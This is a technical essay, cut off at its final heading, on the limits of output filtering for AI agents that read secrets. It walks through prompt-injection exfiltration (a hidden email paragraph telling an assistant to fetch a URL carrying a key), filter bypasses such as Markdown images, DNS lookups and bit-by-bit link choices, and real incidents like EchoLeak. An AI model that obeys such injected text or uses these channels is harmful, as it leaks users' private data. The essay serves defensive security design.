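# What output filtering cannot undo once an AI agent has read sensitive data

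## How an agent comes to hold secrets, and where checks can be placed

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions it requests, such as opening a file, searching an inbox or sending a message. To be useful, an agent needs access to private material, and it often also reads text written by strangers. A common safeguard is an output filter, which checks what the model has produced before anyone sees it or any program acts on it, but by then the model has already read its inputs. How much this matters depends on how reading affects the agent and where else in the loop a check could go.

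### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so an agent also needs a program to carry out actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The program executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which produces its next output. A single turn can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

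The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an output. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one and includes the history of earlier turns. So whatever a tool returns normally stays in the context, and the model computes every later output from text that includes it.

Many secrets get in this way unintentionally. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a debugging command that listed a machine's running processes. One of the listed command lines contained a cloud service key, so the key went into the agent's transcript and on to the company hosting the model. Skills, the add-on packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, also put keys in the transcript when they print them while logging progress. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills and found credential problems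 in 520. Printed or logged output accounted for 73.5% of the issues caused by careless rather than malicious code, because agent frameworks feed printed output into the context.

That share applies only to the flawed skills. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) flagged about 5% of a larger corpus as possibly printing a credential and concluded that actual leaks are rare, though it read the code without running it and so missed secrets that appear only at run time. An agent can also hold a secret from before the task began. Some agents keep memory across sessions (Kim, Liu and colleagues, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, 2026), so a secret stored in one session can reappear in a later one.

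### The email example

Alice asks her agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to her manager. Two of the emails are routine, and the third comes from an attacker. The agent can also access a customer file and a 128-bit service key, a long random number that gives a program access to one of the company's services. It has tools to send email and to fetch web addresses.

The attacker's email looks like a supplier's query. Lower down, a paragraph in small, pale type tells any assistant processing the message to look up the service key and fetch a web address with the key added to the end before summarising the email. The attacker owns the server at that address and can read the key in its log of incoming requests.

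The model requests the three emails, and the program appends them to the context. The model should then write a summary, but if it follows the hidden paragraph, it instead outputs a call that reads the key, and the program appends the key to the context. Next, the model outputs a fetch call with the key in the address. It then writes the summary, which the manager receives. The summary may be accurate and harmless, in which case a filter that inspects only the summary finds nothing to block.

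The attacker's email is untrusted content, meaning text or images that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered. The hidden paragraph is a prompt injection, an instruction in content the agent reads that the model then follows. Email and web fetching are sinks, routes by which data can reach someone outside, and sending the key to the attacker is exfiltration. An injection need not come from a criminal. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data, which it had done as an anti-abuse measure.

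### Why the model cannot be relied on to tell data from instructions

A similar weakness in databases, SQL injection, can be fixed. A program can set the structure of a query before inserting untrusted text, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this fix does not work for language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation distinguishes a command from a quotation.

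Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping the user's request in one kind of tag and tool results in another, and by training models to give the user's text priority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models represent those tags internally. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on identical passages in different tags, so that it could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they put text written by real users in the tags for tool output. Across four models, the probe still gave this text a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, which means that its style had more influence than its tag.

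They also hid a theft command in web pages that an agent had to summarise, varying the words around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model registered the command least strongly as user text, and 70% when it did so most strongly. This correlation could have other causes, since wording that resembles a user's might also be more persuasive. Their separate test with forged reasoning gives stronger evidence, because rephrasing the forgery while keeping its argument cut success from 61% to 10%. The probe results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the researchers leave larger models to future work.

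Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a formal version. Take a representation from inside the model and guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. With equal numbers of each, the lowest achievable error rate is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance between the two groups of representations, equals 1 if the groups never overlap and 0 if they are identical. Any overlap therefore leaves some error. For the layers where the model settles on an action, though, the paper assumes the overlap and does not prove it, and the measurements by Ye and colleagues are probably the better reason to believe in it. An error above zero can also be very small.

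Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, cites a July 2026 evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's coding agent in its auto mode, where automated review replaces the user's approval of each action. Willison still asks how any such review would catch a project's instructions to run a malicious package with an innocent-sounding name. Saying that a model "cannot reliably separate" instructions from data therefore means that separation is not guaranteed. A designer may reasonably expect most injections to fail against a strong model, but has no basis for assuming that any given one will.

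### The lethal trifecta, in either order

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an injection steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that meets all three into collecting the data and sending it out, as researchers showed with the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft. Willison considers the outgoing route the easiest to remove. That is only partly true for Alice, whose task never needs the fetch tool but does need to send an email.

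An agent that reads both a key and an attacker's email can leak the key whichever it reads first. If it reads the key first, the key is already in the context when the email's instruction arrives, and a single fetch call can send it out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models a case like this, in which an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and then fetches an address containing the number, although her request involved no fetching. If the agent reads the email first, the instruction stays in the context. Once the agent reads the key, whether for a legitimate purpose or to follow the instruction, the next tool call can send it out.

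An agent can read secrets before or after it opens strangers' mail, so a rule against opening such mail after reading secrets covers only one order. A rule against reading secrets after opening the mail fails if a secret is already in the agent's memory. The risk depends on whether a sink, a channel through which data can leave, remains open once both the secret and the mail are present. Dongol proves a fence theorem showing that, under stated assumptions, leaks stop if, by its first untrusted read, the agent has permanently lost every tool an injection could call.

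### Four places for a check

The loop offers four points at which something other than the model can intervene.

| Place | What the check can go by | What it could do in Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Before a read | The item requested, the task, and what the agent has read so far | Refuse the request for the service key, which a summary does not need |
| Between the read and the context | The content and its source | Remove the hidden paragraph, or withhold the email's text from the model that chooses actions |
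| Before a tool call | The tool, its arguments, and the record of earlier reads | Block the fetch to the attacker's address |
| After the output | The text the model has produced | Stop a summary that contains the key |

The last two checks, on the model's output and on its actions, can happen at the same time, because a tool call is itself model output. An output filter searches the text of the call for anything that looks like a secret, while a check on the action can determine whether an agent that has read a stranger's email should be allowed to fetch any web address.

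Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes software that checks a tool call against a policy before it runs and examines the result afterwards. The software can place untrusted content, such as the text of an email, in a variable, so that the main model's input indicates that the email exists but doesn't include its text.

### What a late check cannot undo

An output filter cannot undo the influence of text the agent has already read. Once an attacker's paragraph is in the context, it can affect which file the agent opens next or what its summary leaves out. If the filter blocks one bad output, the paragraph is still in the context for the agent's next attempt.

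A secret can also influence a model's output when the model doesn't reveal it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a secret number, told them to protect it, and then asked them for unrelated things. All eight refused to reveal the number when asked directly. But a decoder trained on each model's response patterns recovered two-digit secrets perfectly from two of the models, and four-digit secrets 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6. The attack requires that the attacker know the secret's length, that the instructions single out the protected value, and that the decoder have several responses to work from. Two of the models leaked nothing measurable when the secret had four or more digits. The experiment shows that a secret's absence from a text is weak evidence that the text is independent of it. It does not show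 that ordinary summaries would leak Alice's key, because a 128-bit key runs to 39 decimal digits, and the best result at eight digits was 41% of individual digits correct.

An agent that reads a secret may also leave copies of it in several places. Codex resends the conversation with every request, and when the conversation grows too long, replaces it with a condensed version meant to preserve the model's understanding. Persistent memory and the security log may hold further copies. David C suggests that operators consider logging the model's full input and output to spot attacks, but this would also record any secret that passed through. Restarting the agent with an empty context ends the secret's influence on that run only if nothing in memory or a saved file brings the material back.

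Output filtering also cannot undo a disclosure that has already happened. If the fetch call ran at the third step, blocking the summary at the fourth does not recover what the call sent. If an outside company hosts the model, that company received the key when the program sent it the enlarged context, before the model had produced the next output for a filter to check. Alice's employer can cancel the key and issue a new one, but it can't do anything equivalent for the customer file.

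### Theft and mistake

None of this requires an attacker. Suppose all three emails are genuine and one mentions a colleague's medical leave, which the agent includes in the summary for the manager. In a similar example from Microsoft, an agent handling a user's unanswered emails finds a sales preview from Priya and a question from Marco, who isn't yet allowed to see the figures. The agent might use the preview to answer him.

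In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three agents for data leakage on 12 office and personal tasks, with no attacker present. In one task, the agent had to send a meeting summary to an outside firm, working from notes that also discussed whether to sue that firm. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model and the test set-up. One model met every safety criterion in all 60 of its runs on the Singapore scenarios in one set-up, but in only 60% of its completed runs on the Korean ones. This gap is a reason to distrust any single figure for how careful an agent is.

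A detector of malicious instructions does not help in Marco's case, because there are none to detect. A rule about which data may go to which recipient covers both his case and an attack, although an attacker will search for gaps in the rule, which a mistaken agent does not do.

### Four designs that act earlier

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) traces recent designs to older security principles, chiefly that a program should have only the privileges its task needs and that a small, predictable component outside the model should approve or refuse each action. Credential scoping limits what the agent's keys permit, and can also keep the keys outside the agent, with a credential broker that adds them to approved requests. Information-flow control labels data with who may read it and how far to trust its source,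 then checks the labels against the destination before a tool call runs. In a dual-LLM design, a planner that never sees untrusted content chooses the actions, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that content. A capability-based architecture attaches unforgeable permissions to individual values, and ordinary code refuses any action whose values lack the right permission.

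## Work out what an output filter can and cannot catch

Designs that act earlier take effort and block some useful work, so a designer needs to know how much protection a good output filter could provide instead. That depends partly on the kind of filter, but some leaks leave no trace in the output, so no output filter can catch them.

### What each kind of filter inspects

A deployed agent may use several of these checks at once.

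| Filter | What it inspects | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Secret-pattern matching | The text, for a known secret or anything in the format of a key | Stops the service key if it appears as written, but not a colleague's medical leave |
| Decoy keys | The text, for fake keys planted among the real ones | Raises an alarm if the agent copies out a decoy |
| Classifier | The text, scored by a model trained on examples of leaks and of harmless output | May stop an extract from the customer file if it resembles the training examples |
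| Second model as judge | The text, plus any records or rules the designer supplies | May recognise a customer's details in a paraphrase |
| Link removal | Web addresses and images in the text | Removes a link containing the key from the summary, but does not affect a fetch call |
| Destination allow-list | The recipient or web host, whatever the content | Refuses the attacker's server, but passes anything addressed to the manager |

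The text to check includes tool calls, since the key in the email example is sent through one. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) built a prototype monitor for stolen credentials. They describe tool-call arguments as "a severe structural blind spot" in the prototype and recommend running the same checks on the arguments before the call goes out.

Decoy keys, which security engineers also call honeytokens or canaries, work because nobody has a legitimate reason to send one. A decoy in an output is therefore strong evidence of a leak. Chauhan and Revankar generate decoys from the character patterns of real keys, so that an attacker cannot pick them out by format. If the context holds *m* real keys and *k* decoys, and the attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is

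$$\Pr(\text{detect}) = \frac{k}{m+k}\,(1-\beta),$$

where β is the chance that the scanner misses a decoy that has leaked. In their small test the scanner caught 99% of leaked decoys. One real key among nine decoys would then give 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. The estimate collapses if anything in the context indicates which key is real. Decoy keys also do nothing for the customer file.

Unlike string matching, a judge model can recognise a secret that has been reworded. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a narrow version of such a judge, which receives only the protected records and the proposed output. It passes the output only if it is unrelated in meaning to every record. The paper reports very low leakage. It attributes this to the simplicity of giving a yes-or-no answer about two fixed inputs, and to tracking which records need protection with ordinary software, which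 an attacker cannot manipulate with words. The judge does not receive the attacker's email, apart from any parts repeated in the proposed output.

Some mail and chat programs load images from the web automatically, so displaying a message can send a request to a stranger's server. Removing links prevents this only if the filter recognises every form a link can take, and the EchoLeak attack got past a filter of this kind. Rewording the text doesn't get it past a destination allow-list, but the list doesn't stop sensitive data from going to a permitted recipient.

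Filters miss some leaks and block some harmless text. *PRISM* (2026) defines the goal as detecting protected secrets as well as possible while keeping the share of harmless tasks with altered output below a chosen limit. In Chauhan and Revankar's tests on single-message attacks, a scanner for decoys caught 30% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on harmless prompts. An output sanitiser, which looks for secrets in the text more generally, caught 55% and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless prompts. If one output in a thousand were an attack, that sanitiser would raise about 145 false alarms for each real attack it caught, and reviewers would probably stop reading the alarms.

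### The confinement problem

The difficulty is older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can give private data to someone else's program and be sure that the program passes it to nobody else. If the program does its job badly, its wrong answers are evidence of that, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

Lampson listed several ways a program could leak data, from files that its owner could collect later to small changes in the computer's load that another program could measure. The bill is the closest to an agent's situation. The owner has to receive a bill, so the customer cannot forbid it, and the program can encode data in the amount. Restricting the format of bills can reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but reducing it to zero takes much more. If Alice asked her agent to answer the supplier's query, the answer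 would be a channel like the bill, because the task requires it and a useful answer always leaves the model some choice of words.

One of Lampson's remedies was to let the customer determine everything that goes into such a channel, for example by calculating the bill from a published price list. Alice could do the same by fixing the recipient and the wording before the agent reads the email. Where that is impractical, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting how much information the channel can carry. He also required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next, and an agent with persistent memory does not meet that condition.

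Unlike Lampson's suspect program, Alice's agent does not belong to the attacker. But a successful injection gives the attacker some control over the agent's output, which makes the same channels available.

### Leakage is a difference between two runs

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the goal an exact form, noninterference: what an observer sees does not depend on the secret at all. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates their definition as a comparison. Take any sequence of actions α that the users of a system perform. Then delete the actions of everyone who should have no influence on a particular observer, and call the result purge(α). The system is secure if, for every α and every action *a* by the observer,

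$$\mathrm{output}(\mathrm{run}(s_0,\alpha),\,a) = \mathrm{output}(\mathrm{run}(s_0,\mathrm{purge}(\alpha)),\,a),$$

where *s*₀ is the starting state and run gives the state that a sequence of actions leads to. In words, the observer gets the same answer whether or not the secret activity took place.

For an agent, changing the secret is more natural than deleting actions. *AgentSecBench* (2026) starts from the question of whether varying a protected input can affect an observable output. For example, Alice's agent could run twice on the same request and emails, once with her real service key and once with a different key. If the attacker's server receives something different because the key is different, the key has leaked, at least in part. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can also differ by chance. *PACE* (2026) therefore compares probabilities. Everything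 that leaves the agent, including its final answer, should be equally likely with either secret, within a small tolerance δ. The paper uses this as a yardstick and does not claim that its own defence meets it.

An output filter inspects one run, so it has nothing to compare that run with. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example with two programs. The first may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule about which. The second always outputs the secret bit. The first program's possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, while the second reveals the secret every time. Both can print a 1, and nothing in that 1 shows which program printed it. Clarkson and Schneider use the term hyperproperty for a requirement like noninterference, which applies to the whole set of runs a system could produce and has no meaning for one run alone.

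Suppose Alice's summary describes the supplier's query as urgent. If the agent would have written "urgent" whatever the key was, the word reveals nothing about the key. If the agent writes "urgent" only when the key's first bit is 1, the same word in the same summary reveals that bit.

A monitor cannot determine how much an agent leaks just by collecting more messages. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) shows that, when the sender chooses at random, even the exact distribution of its messages does not determine how much they leak. If half of an agent's summaries contain "urgent", the agent might be adding the word at random, or adding it whenever a secret bit equals 1, which happens half the time. To tell these apart, a monitor would need a trusted record of which secret went with which message.

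In a test environment, the designer can run the agent twice with different secret data and compare the outputs. Dongol uses this method to disprove an agent's security. Given the same injected email, the agent makes a different fetch call for each of two account numbers. A test like this can prove that an agent leaks, but not that it never leaks, because a different email might succeed where the tested one failed.

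*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a single run of a live system and can stop it. These monitors cannot enforce an information-flow policy exactly, but they can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the flow, such as "send nothing after reading a file". To enforce this rule, the monitor only has to record whether a file has been read. But applied to Alice's emails, the rule would block the summary as well as the theft.

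### Three limits on judging outputs

Noninterference is not a rule about single outputs, so a designer might settle for one that is, such as "no output may reveal the key in any form". Three mathematical results are relevant to such rules, but their assumptions differ enough that summarizing them together as "filtering is impossible" is misleading.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that judge what an output means, not only which characters it contains. They assume that the model can apply a reversible transformation, such as a cipher, to its output when instructed to. They also assume that a forbidden text remains forbidden after the transformation if the recipient can reverse it. This seems right, because an enciphered key is as useful as a plain one to someone who can decipher it. From these assumptions, they prove that a filter with no information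 about which transformations the recipient can reverse must permit every output or none.

The proof starts with a filter that permits some texts and forbids others. We can take a set of forbidden texts and an equally large set of permitted ones, and pair each forbidden text with a permitted one. This pairing is a reversible transformation, so any permitted text in the set could be an encoded forbidden text, and the filter should have forbidden it too. Unlike many impossibility proofs, this one holds for outputs of limited length.

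The argument depends largely on requiring certainty, which means a filter must block any text the recipient might have the cipher to decode. A designer who accepts a small risk need not block every such text. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that models often make mistakes when transforming text, although access to a code interpreter reduces them, and that an attacker rarely knows exactly which outputs a filter permits. Their theorem does not cover filters that examine the model's inputs together with its outputs, or its internal activations. Examining inputs could help protect Alice's agent, because the instruction to disguise the key would have to arrive in an email that the filter could also read.

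Filters are also limited by computing time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, however many processors work on them. Starting from any harmless model, they construct a second one that hides a puzzle containing a harmful message in its outputs. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. The second model instead uses an encrypted message that looks random, so its text reads like the original's. If time-lock puzzles exist, no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

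The theorem holds for a model and a definition of harm that Ball and colleagues constructed for the proof. In the proof, a "harmfulness oracle" solves the puzzle and reads the message. The oracle represents the output's consequences in the world, and it does more computation than any efficient filter could. An attacker reading a server log has ordinary resources, so the theorem fits Alice's case less closely than the argument about ciphers does. For a designer, the theorem is mainly a warning that making a judge model stronger does not guarantee that it can judge every output.

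Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, identify when a perfect filter is possible. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is sound if it blocks all of them, permissive if it passes everything else, and exact if it does both. Either property alone is trivial to achieve, by blocking everything or passing everything. They assume that the model could produce any finite string, and prove that an exact guard then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always terminates and correctly determines whether an output is forbidden. An exact guard would itself be such an algorithm, which proves one direction. If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs, and every sound guard blocks infinitely many harmless ones. This remains true if the guard is a language model.

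A filter can check with certainty whether an output contains a banned phrase, such as the 32 hexadecimal digits of Alice's service key. But Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible script, whether running it would send out the customer file.

Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks actions can exactly enforce any policy that names a set of forbidden actions, provided that it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. The monitor does not have to predict what a script will do, because it checks each action when the script attempts it. For example, it can enforce "This agent may not call the fetch tool." To enforce "This agent may not send an email that reveals the key," the monitor has to judge the text before delivery, because sending email is permitted and the harm is in the text. It then faces the same limit as a guard.

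Real models have a maximum output length, so they cannot produce every string, and for any fixed length an exact guard exists in principle. But if a policy is undecidable without the length limit, no general method can construct that guard. Alice's designer has a more practical problem. A scanner can perfectly enforce the policy "the key does not appear as written", which is decidable but too narrow. The designer wants nothing sent out to depend on the key, and that policy cannot be defined as a set of allowed outputs, so even a perfect guard would not enforce it.

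### How little it takes to carry a key

Glukhov and colleagues point out that a filter need permit only two different outputs for a secret to get through, one bit at a time, if the model can be made to choose between them according to the secret. The number of choices needed is easy to calculate. A choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so a key of 128 bits needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{128}{\log_2 N} \right\rceil$$

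choices. Suppose a filter allows Alice's agent to open any of 8 approved links, and the attacker can see which ones it opens and in what order. Each choice carries 3 bits, and 43 choices carry the whole key. Every link is on the approved list, and none contains any part of the key. With two links the number is 128, and with 1,024 it is 13.

These are minimums because they assume the model follows the scheme without error. A model that makes mistakes needs repetition, which slows the leak. Lampson made the same observation about noisy channels, noting that suitable coding gets the data through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

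Limiting the number of choices protects bulk data well, keys only if the company replaces them often, and yes-or-no facts hardly at all. At ten link choices a day, the key would leak by the fifth day, while a one-megabyte customer file would take about 730 years. Whether a particular colleague is on medical leave is a single bit, so one choice could reveal it.

Slow leaks are also hard to detect one message at a time. Chauhan and Revankar made 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, with small leaks in four to eight turns. Matching the text of the secret caught none of them, scanning for decoys caught 6%, and a general safety classifier caught 12%. A monitor that added up its estimate of the leakage from turn to turn caught 90%, with no false blocks. The test set is small, and the researchers wrote it themselves. The monitor tended to miss conversations that leaked early and ended soon,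 and an attacker could reset its running total by starting a new session. The true leakage can also exceed the monitor's estimate, so a conversation that stays under its threshold may still have leaked a lot.

Repeated attempts matter for filters that judge each output separately, too. If a filter catches 99% of attempts, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is

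$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The chance of at least one leak reaches 50% after 69 attempts. Keeping it below 1% over 100 attempts requires a filter that catches about 99.99%. These figures rely on the strong assumption that attempts are independent, so the real risk may be lower or higher. A hundred copies of the same email are close to one attempt, since a filter that catches the first will probably catch the rest. An attacker who studies the failures and adjusts will do better than the formula predicts. Alarms help the defender only if someone responds to the first one and stops the remaining attempts.

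### What filters do catch

None of the three theorems sets an average error rate, as Amer and colleagues state explicitly. They also prove that for any probability distribution over outputs and any small error rate, some guard blocks every forbidden output and has less than that chance of blocking a harmless output drawn from the distribution. Such a guard exists because a finite list of texts accounts for nearly all the probability, so a guard could in principle pass the harmless texts on that list and block everything else. No single algorithm can produce such a guard for every case, but the proof removes any basis for saying that filters must fail often.

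Many leaks in ordinary use are also simple. When a careless script prints a key to its log and the agent copies the log into a message, the key appears exactly as written, so pattern matching is the right tool. The same check stops a crude injection that puts the plain key in a web address, provided the check runs before the fetch call. It is also fast. In Chauhan and Revankar's tests, the decoy scanner added 2 milliseconds and the output sanitiser added 50. Accidents like the reply to Marco contain no fixed string to search for, but a judge model given the records has a reasonable chance of detecting the sales figures.

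A filter's good performance on ordinary outputs does not carry over to outputs an attacker has chosen. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit on the expected loss per use, α × σ × λ, where α is the probability that an attacker is behind a given use, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss such an output causes. If one use in a thousand is hostile, one hostile use in a hundred succeeds, and a leaked customer file costs at least £1 million, the expected loss is at least £10 per use. The filter's error rate on ordinary outputs does not enter the calculation. To reduce σ, the designer has to test the filter against people who are trying to defeat it, because its catch rate on last year's attacks will probably overstate how well it works.

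Amer and colleagues warn that a filter that blocks too much can withhold information people need to recognise a danger. For example, a filter that stopped every message about the service key would also stop the agent from telling Alice that the key had leaked. Amer and colleagues recommend restating any requirement about meaning or effect, such as "never reveal customer data", as a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary.

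## Published attacks in which the check came too late

Researchers have shown several times that a deployed agent could leak private data despite its vendor's checks. Their reports describe what each check inspected and how the data got past it. These reports can't show how often filters fail, because researchers publish the attacks that work and rarely count the ones a filter stops.

### EchoLeak

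The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email and files, closely resembles the email example. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws. An attacker outside the company sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks an ordinary question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains confidential details. When the employee's chat window loads the image, it sends those details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

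The security firm Aim Labs built a working version of the attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public material. The attack had to get past an input classifier, a link filter and a browser policy, and it got past the browser policy by using a domain that the policy allowed.

The input classifier checked incoming content for prompt injections, but it let the attacker's email through because the email was worded as a request to its human recipient. It would have flagged an email with open instructions for Copilot to ignore its own instructions and send data somewhere. The attacker also included an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee had no clue where the odd image in Copilot's answer came from.

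The classifier was the only control that acted before Copilot read the email. Once it had failed, the context held both the confidential documents and the attacker's instructions, and the remaining controls could at most stop the data from leaving.

The link filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a notation with more than one way to write a link, and the filter missed one of them. The employee would have had to click a link written that way, but an image written the same way needed no click because the chat window loads images automatically.

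The browser policy listed the domains from which Copilot's page could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked the image. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches a preview of any web address it receives, so a request could reach an unlisted server through that service. The attack sent the image request to Teams with the attacker's address inside it. The browser permitted the request, and the Teams service then contacted the attacker's server.

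Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11. Customers didn't have to do anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against them. Accounts of what Microsoft changed are second-hand. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images, and links in the form the filter had missed, from incoming external content, and that the patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in certain contexts. Both changes act before the text reaches the model. The second doesn't depend on recognising any particular notation, but it makes Copilot less useful to an employee asking about a supplier's email.

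Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. Zenity's *zero click attacks when ttps resurface across platforms* traces EchoLeak's exfiltration method to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger got data out of a Bing agent by making it display an image. Vendors therefore had about two years to block this method before EchoLeak.

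### Leaks through the agent's own tools

In September 2025, the security firm Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent browses the web to answer long questions and can also search a user's Gmail account if the user connects it. The private data was the inbox, and the untrusted input was an email with hidden instructions. The sink was the agent's own browsing tool, which ran on OpenAI's servers, so the attack did not need the user's browser.

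A filter on the finished report would have found nothing, because the data left while the agent was still working. The user's employer could not have detected the leak on its own network either, because the request that carried the data never crossed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after Radware reported it.

In May 2025 another firm, Invariant Labs, demonstrated a leak through GitHub, where many developers store and discuss code. The agent used GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside services. A user asked the agent to look through the open issues, or problem reports, in a public repository. Anyone can file an issue, and one of them contained instructions for the agent. The agent followed them, reading the user's private repositories and copying details into a proposed change to the public one, where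 anyone could read them.

The check that came too late was the user's approval of each tool call. Many users switch to automatic approval, and each call in this attack was an ordinary use of GitHub. The data never went to an unfamiliar domain, so blocking such domains would not have helped. Invariant Labs stressed that the connector's code contained no bug, and recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. GitHub has since added an optional mode that withholds public-repository text written by people without permission to change the code.

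Another coding agent, Devin, failed in a similar way. According to Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, it pasted access tokens for two workplace services into a stranger's website after investigating a GitHub issue that contained malicious text.

Lasso Security tested OpenClaw, an agent that stores its credentials in a plain text file. A malicious installation script put that file's contents into a proposed code change on GitHub. The agent recognised the script as malicious only after running it, when the credentials had already leaked. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* describes similar attacks from inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The data left through approved channels, such as GitHub.

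### Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce has had to repair Agentforce more than once. Its agents work with customer records, some of which start as text that strangers type into web forms. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* reports that Noma Security told Salesforce about one attack on July 28, 2025. By September 8, Salesforce had stopped the agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Capsule Security found that attackers could use public forms to extract corporate data from Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches.

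In September 2026, Zenity's researchers published a further set of flaws, which they named SalesBleed. Poireault (2026) explains in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attacker submitted an entry with hidden instructions through a public form for prospective customers. An agent later processed the entry during normal business, looked up company names and deal sizes, and leaked them.

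The data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the server for a web address. Whoever runs a domain's name server can see which names people look up, so a name that contains data reveals it even if no page loads. The check that came too late was Trusted URLs, a control that redacts links to unapproved addresses, and the attack evaded it. Trusted URLs appears to be the protection Salesforce added after the 2025 attack.

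Zenity reported the bypass to Salesforce in June, and Salesforce fixed it on August 18. As Poireault describes it, the fix repaired the redaction but did not change what the agent could read. Zenity notes that the hidden instructions could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. Another way of getting data out would expose the same records again.

### The July 2026 attacks

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups together four attacks that separate teams published within about ten days in July 2026, on targets ranging from a browser assistant to an agent's stored memory. The browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, is an extension that starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that it never checked whether the click was real. Any other extension in the browser could forge a click and, without any hidden text, make Claude read the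 user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

The untrusted input here was a click, so a detector of malicious instructions had nothing to examine. The other extension was probably also the sink, since extensions can often read what appears on a page. The check that came too late was the request for the user's permission, which the "Act without asking" setting removes. Manifold rates the flaw high severity by default and critical with that setting on. Browsers already mark whether a click came from a person or a script, so the missing check would have been easy to add. Two months later, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reported that a single extension could take over the AI features of five browser products, again including Claude.

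### The Silent Egress experiment

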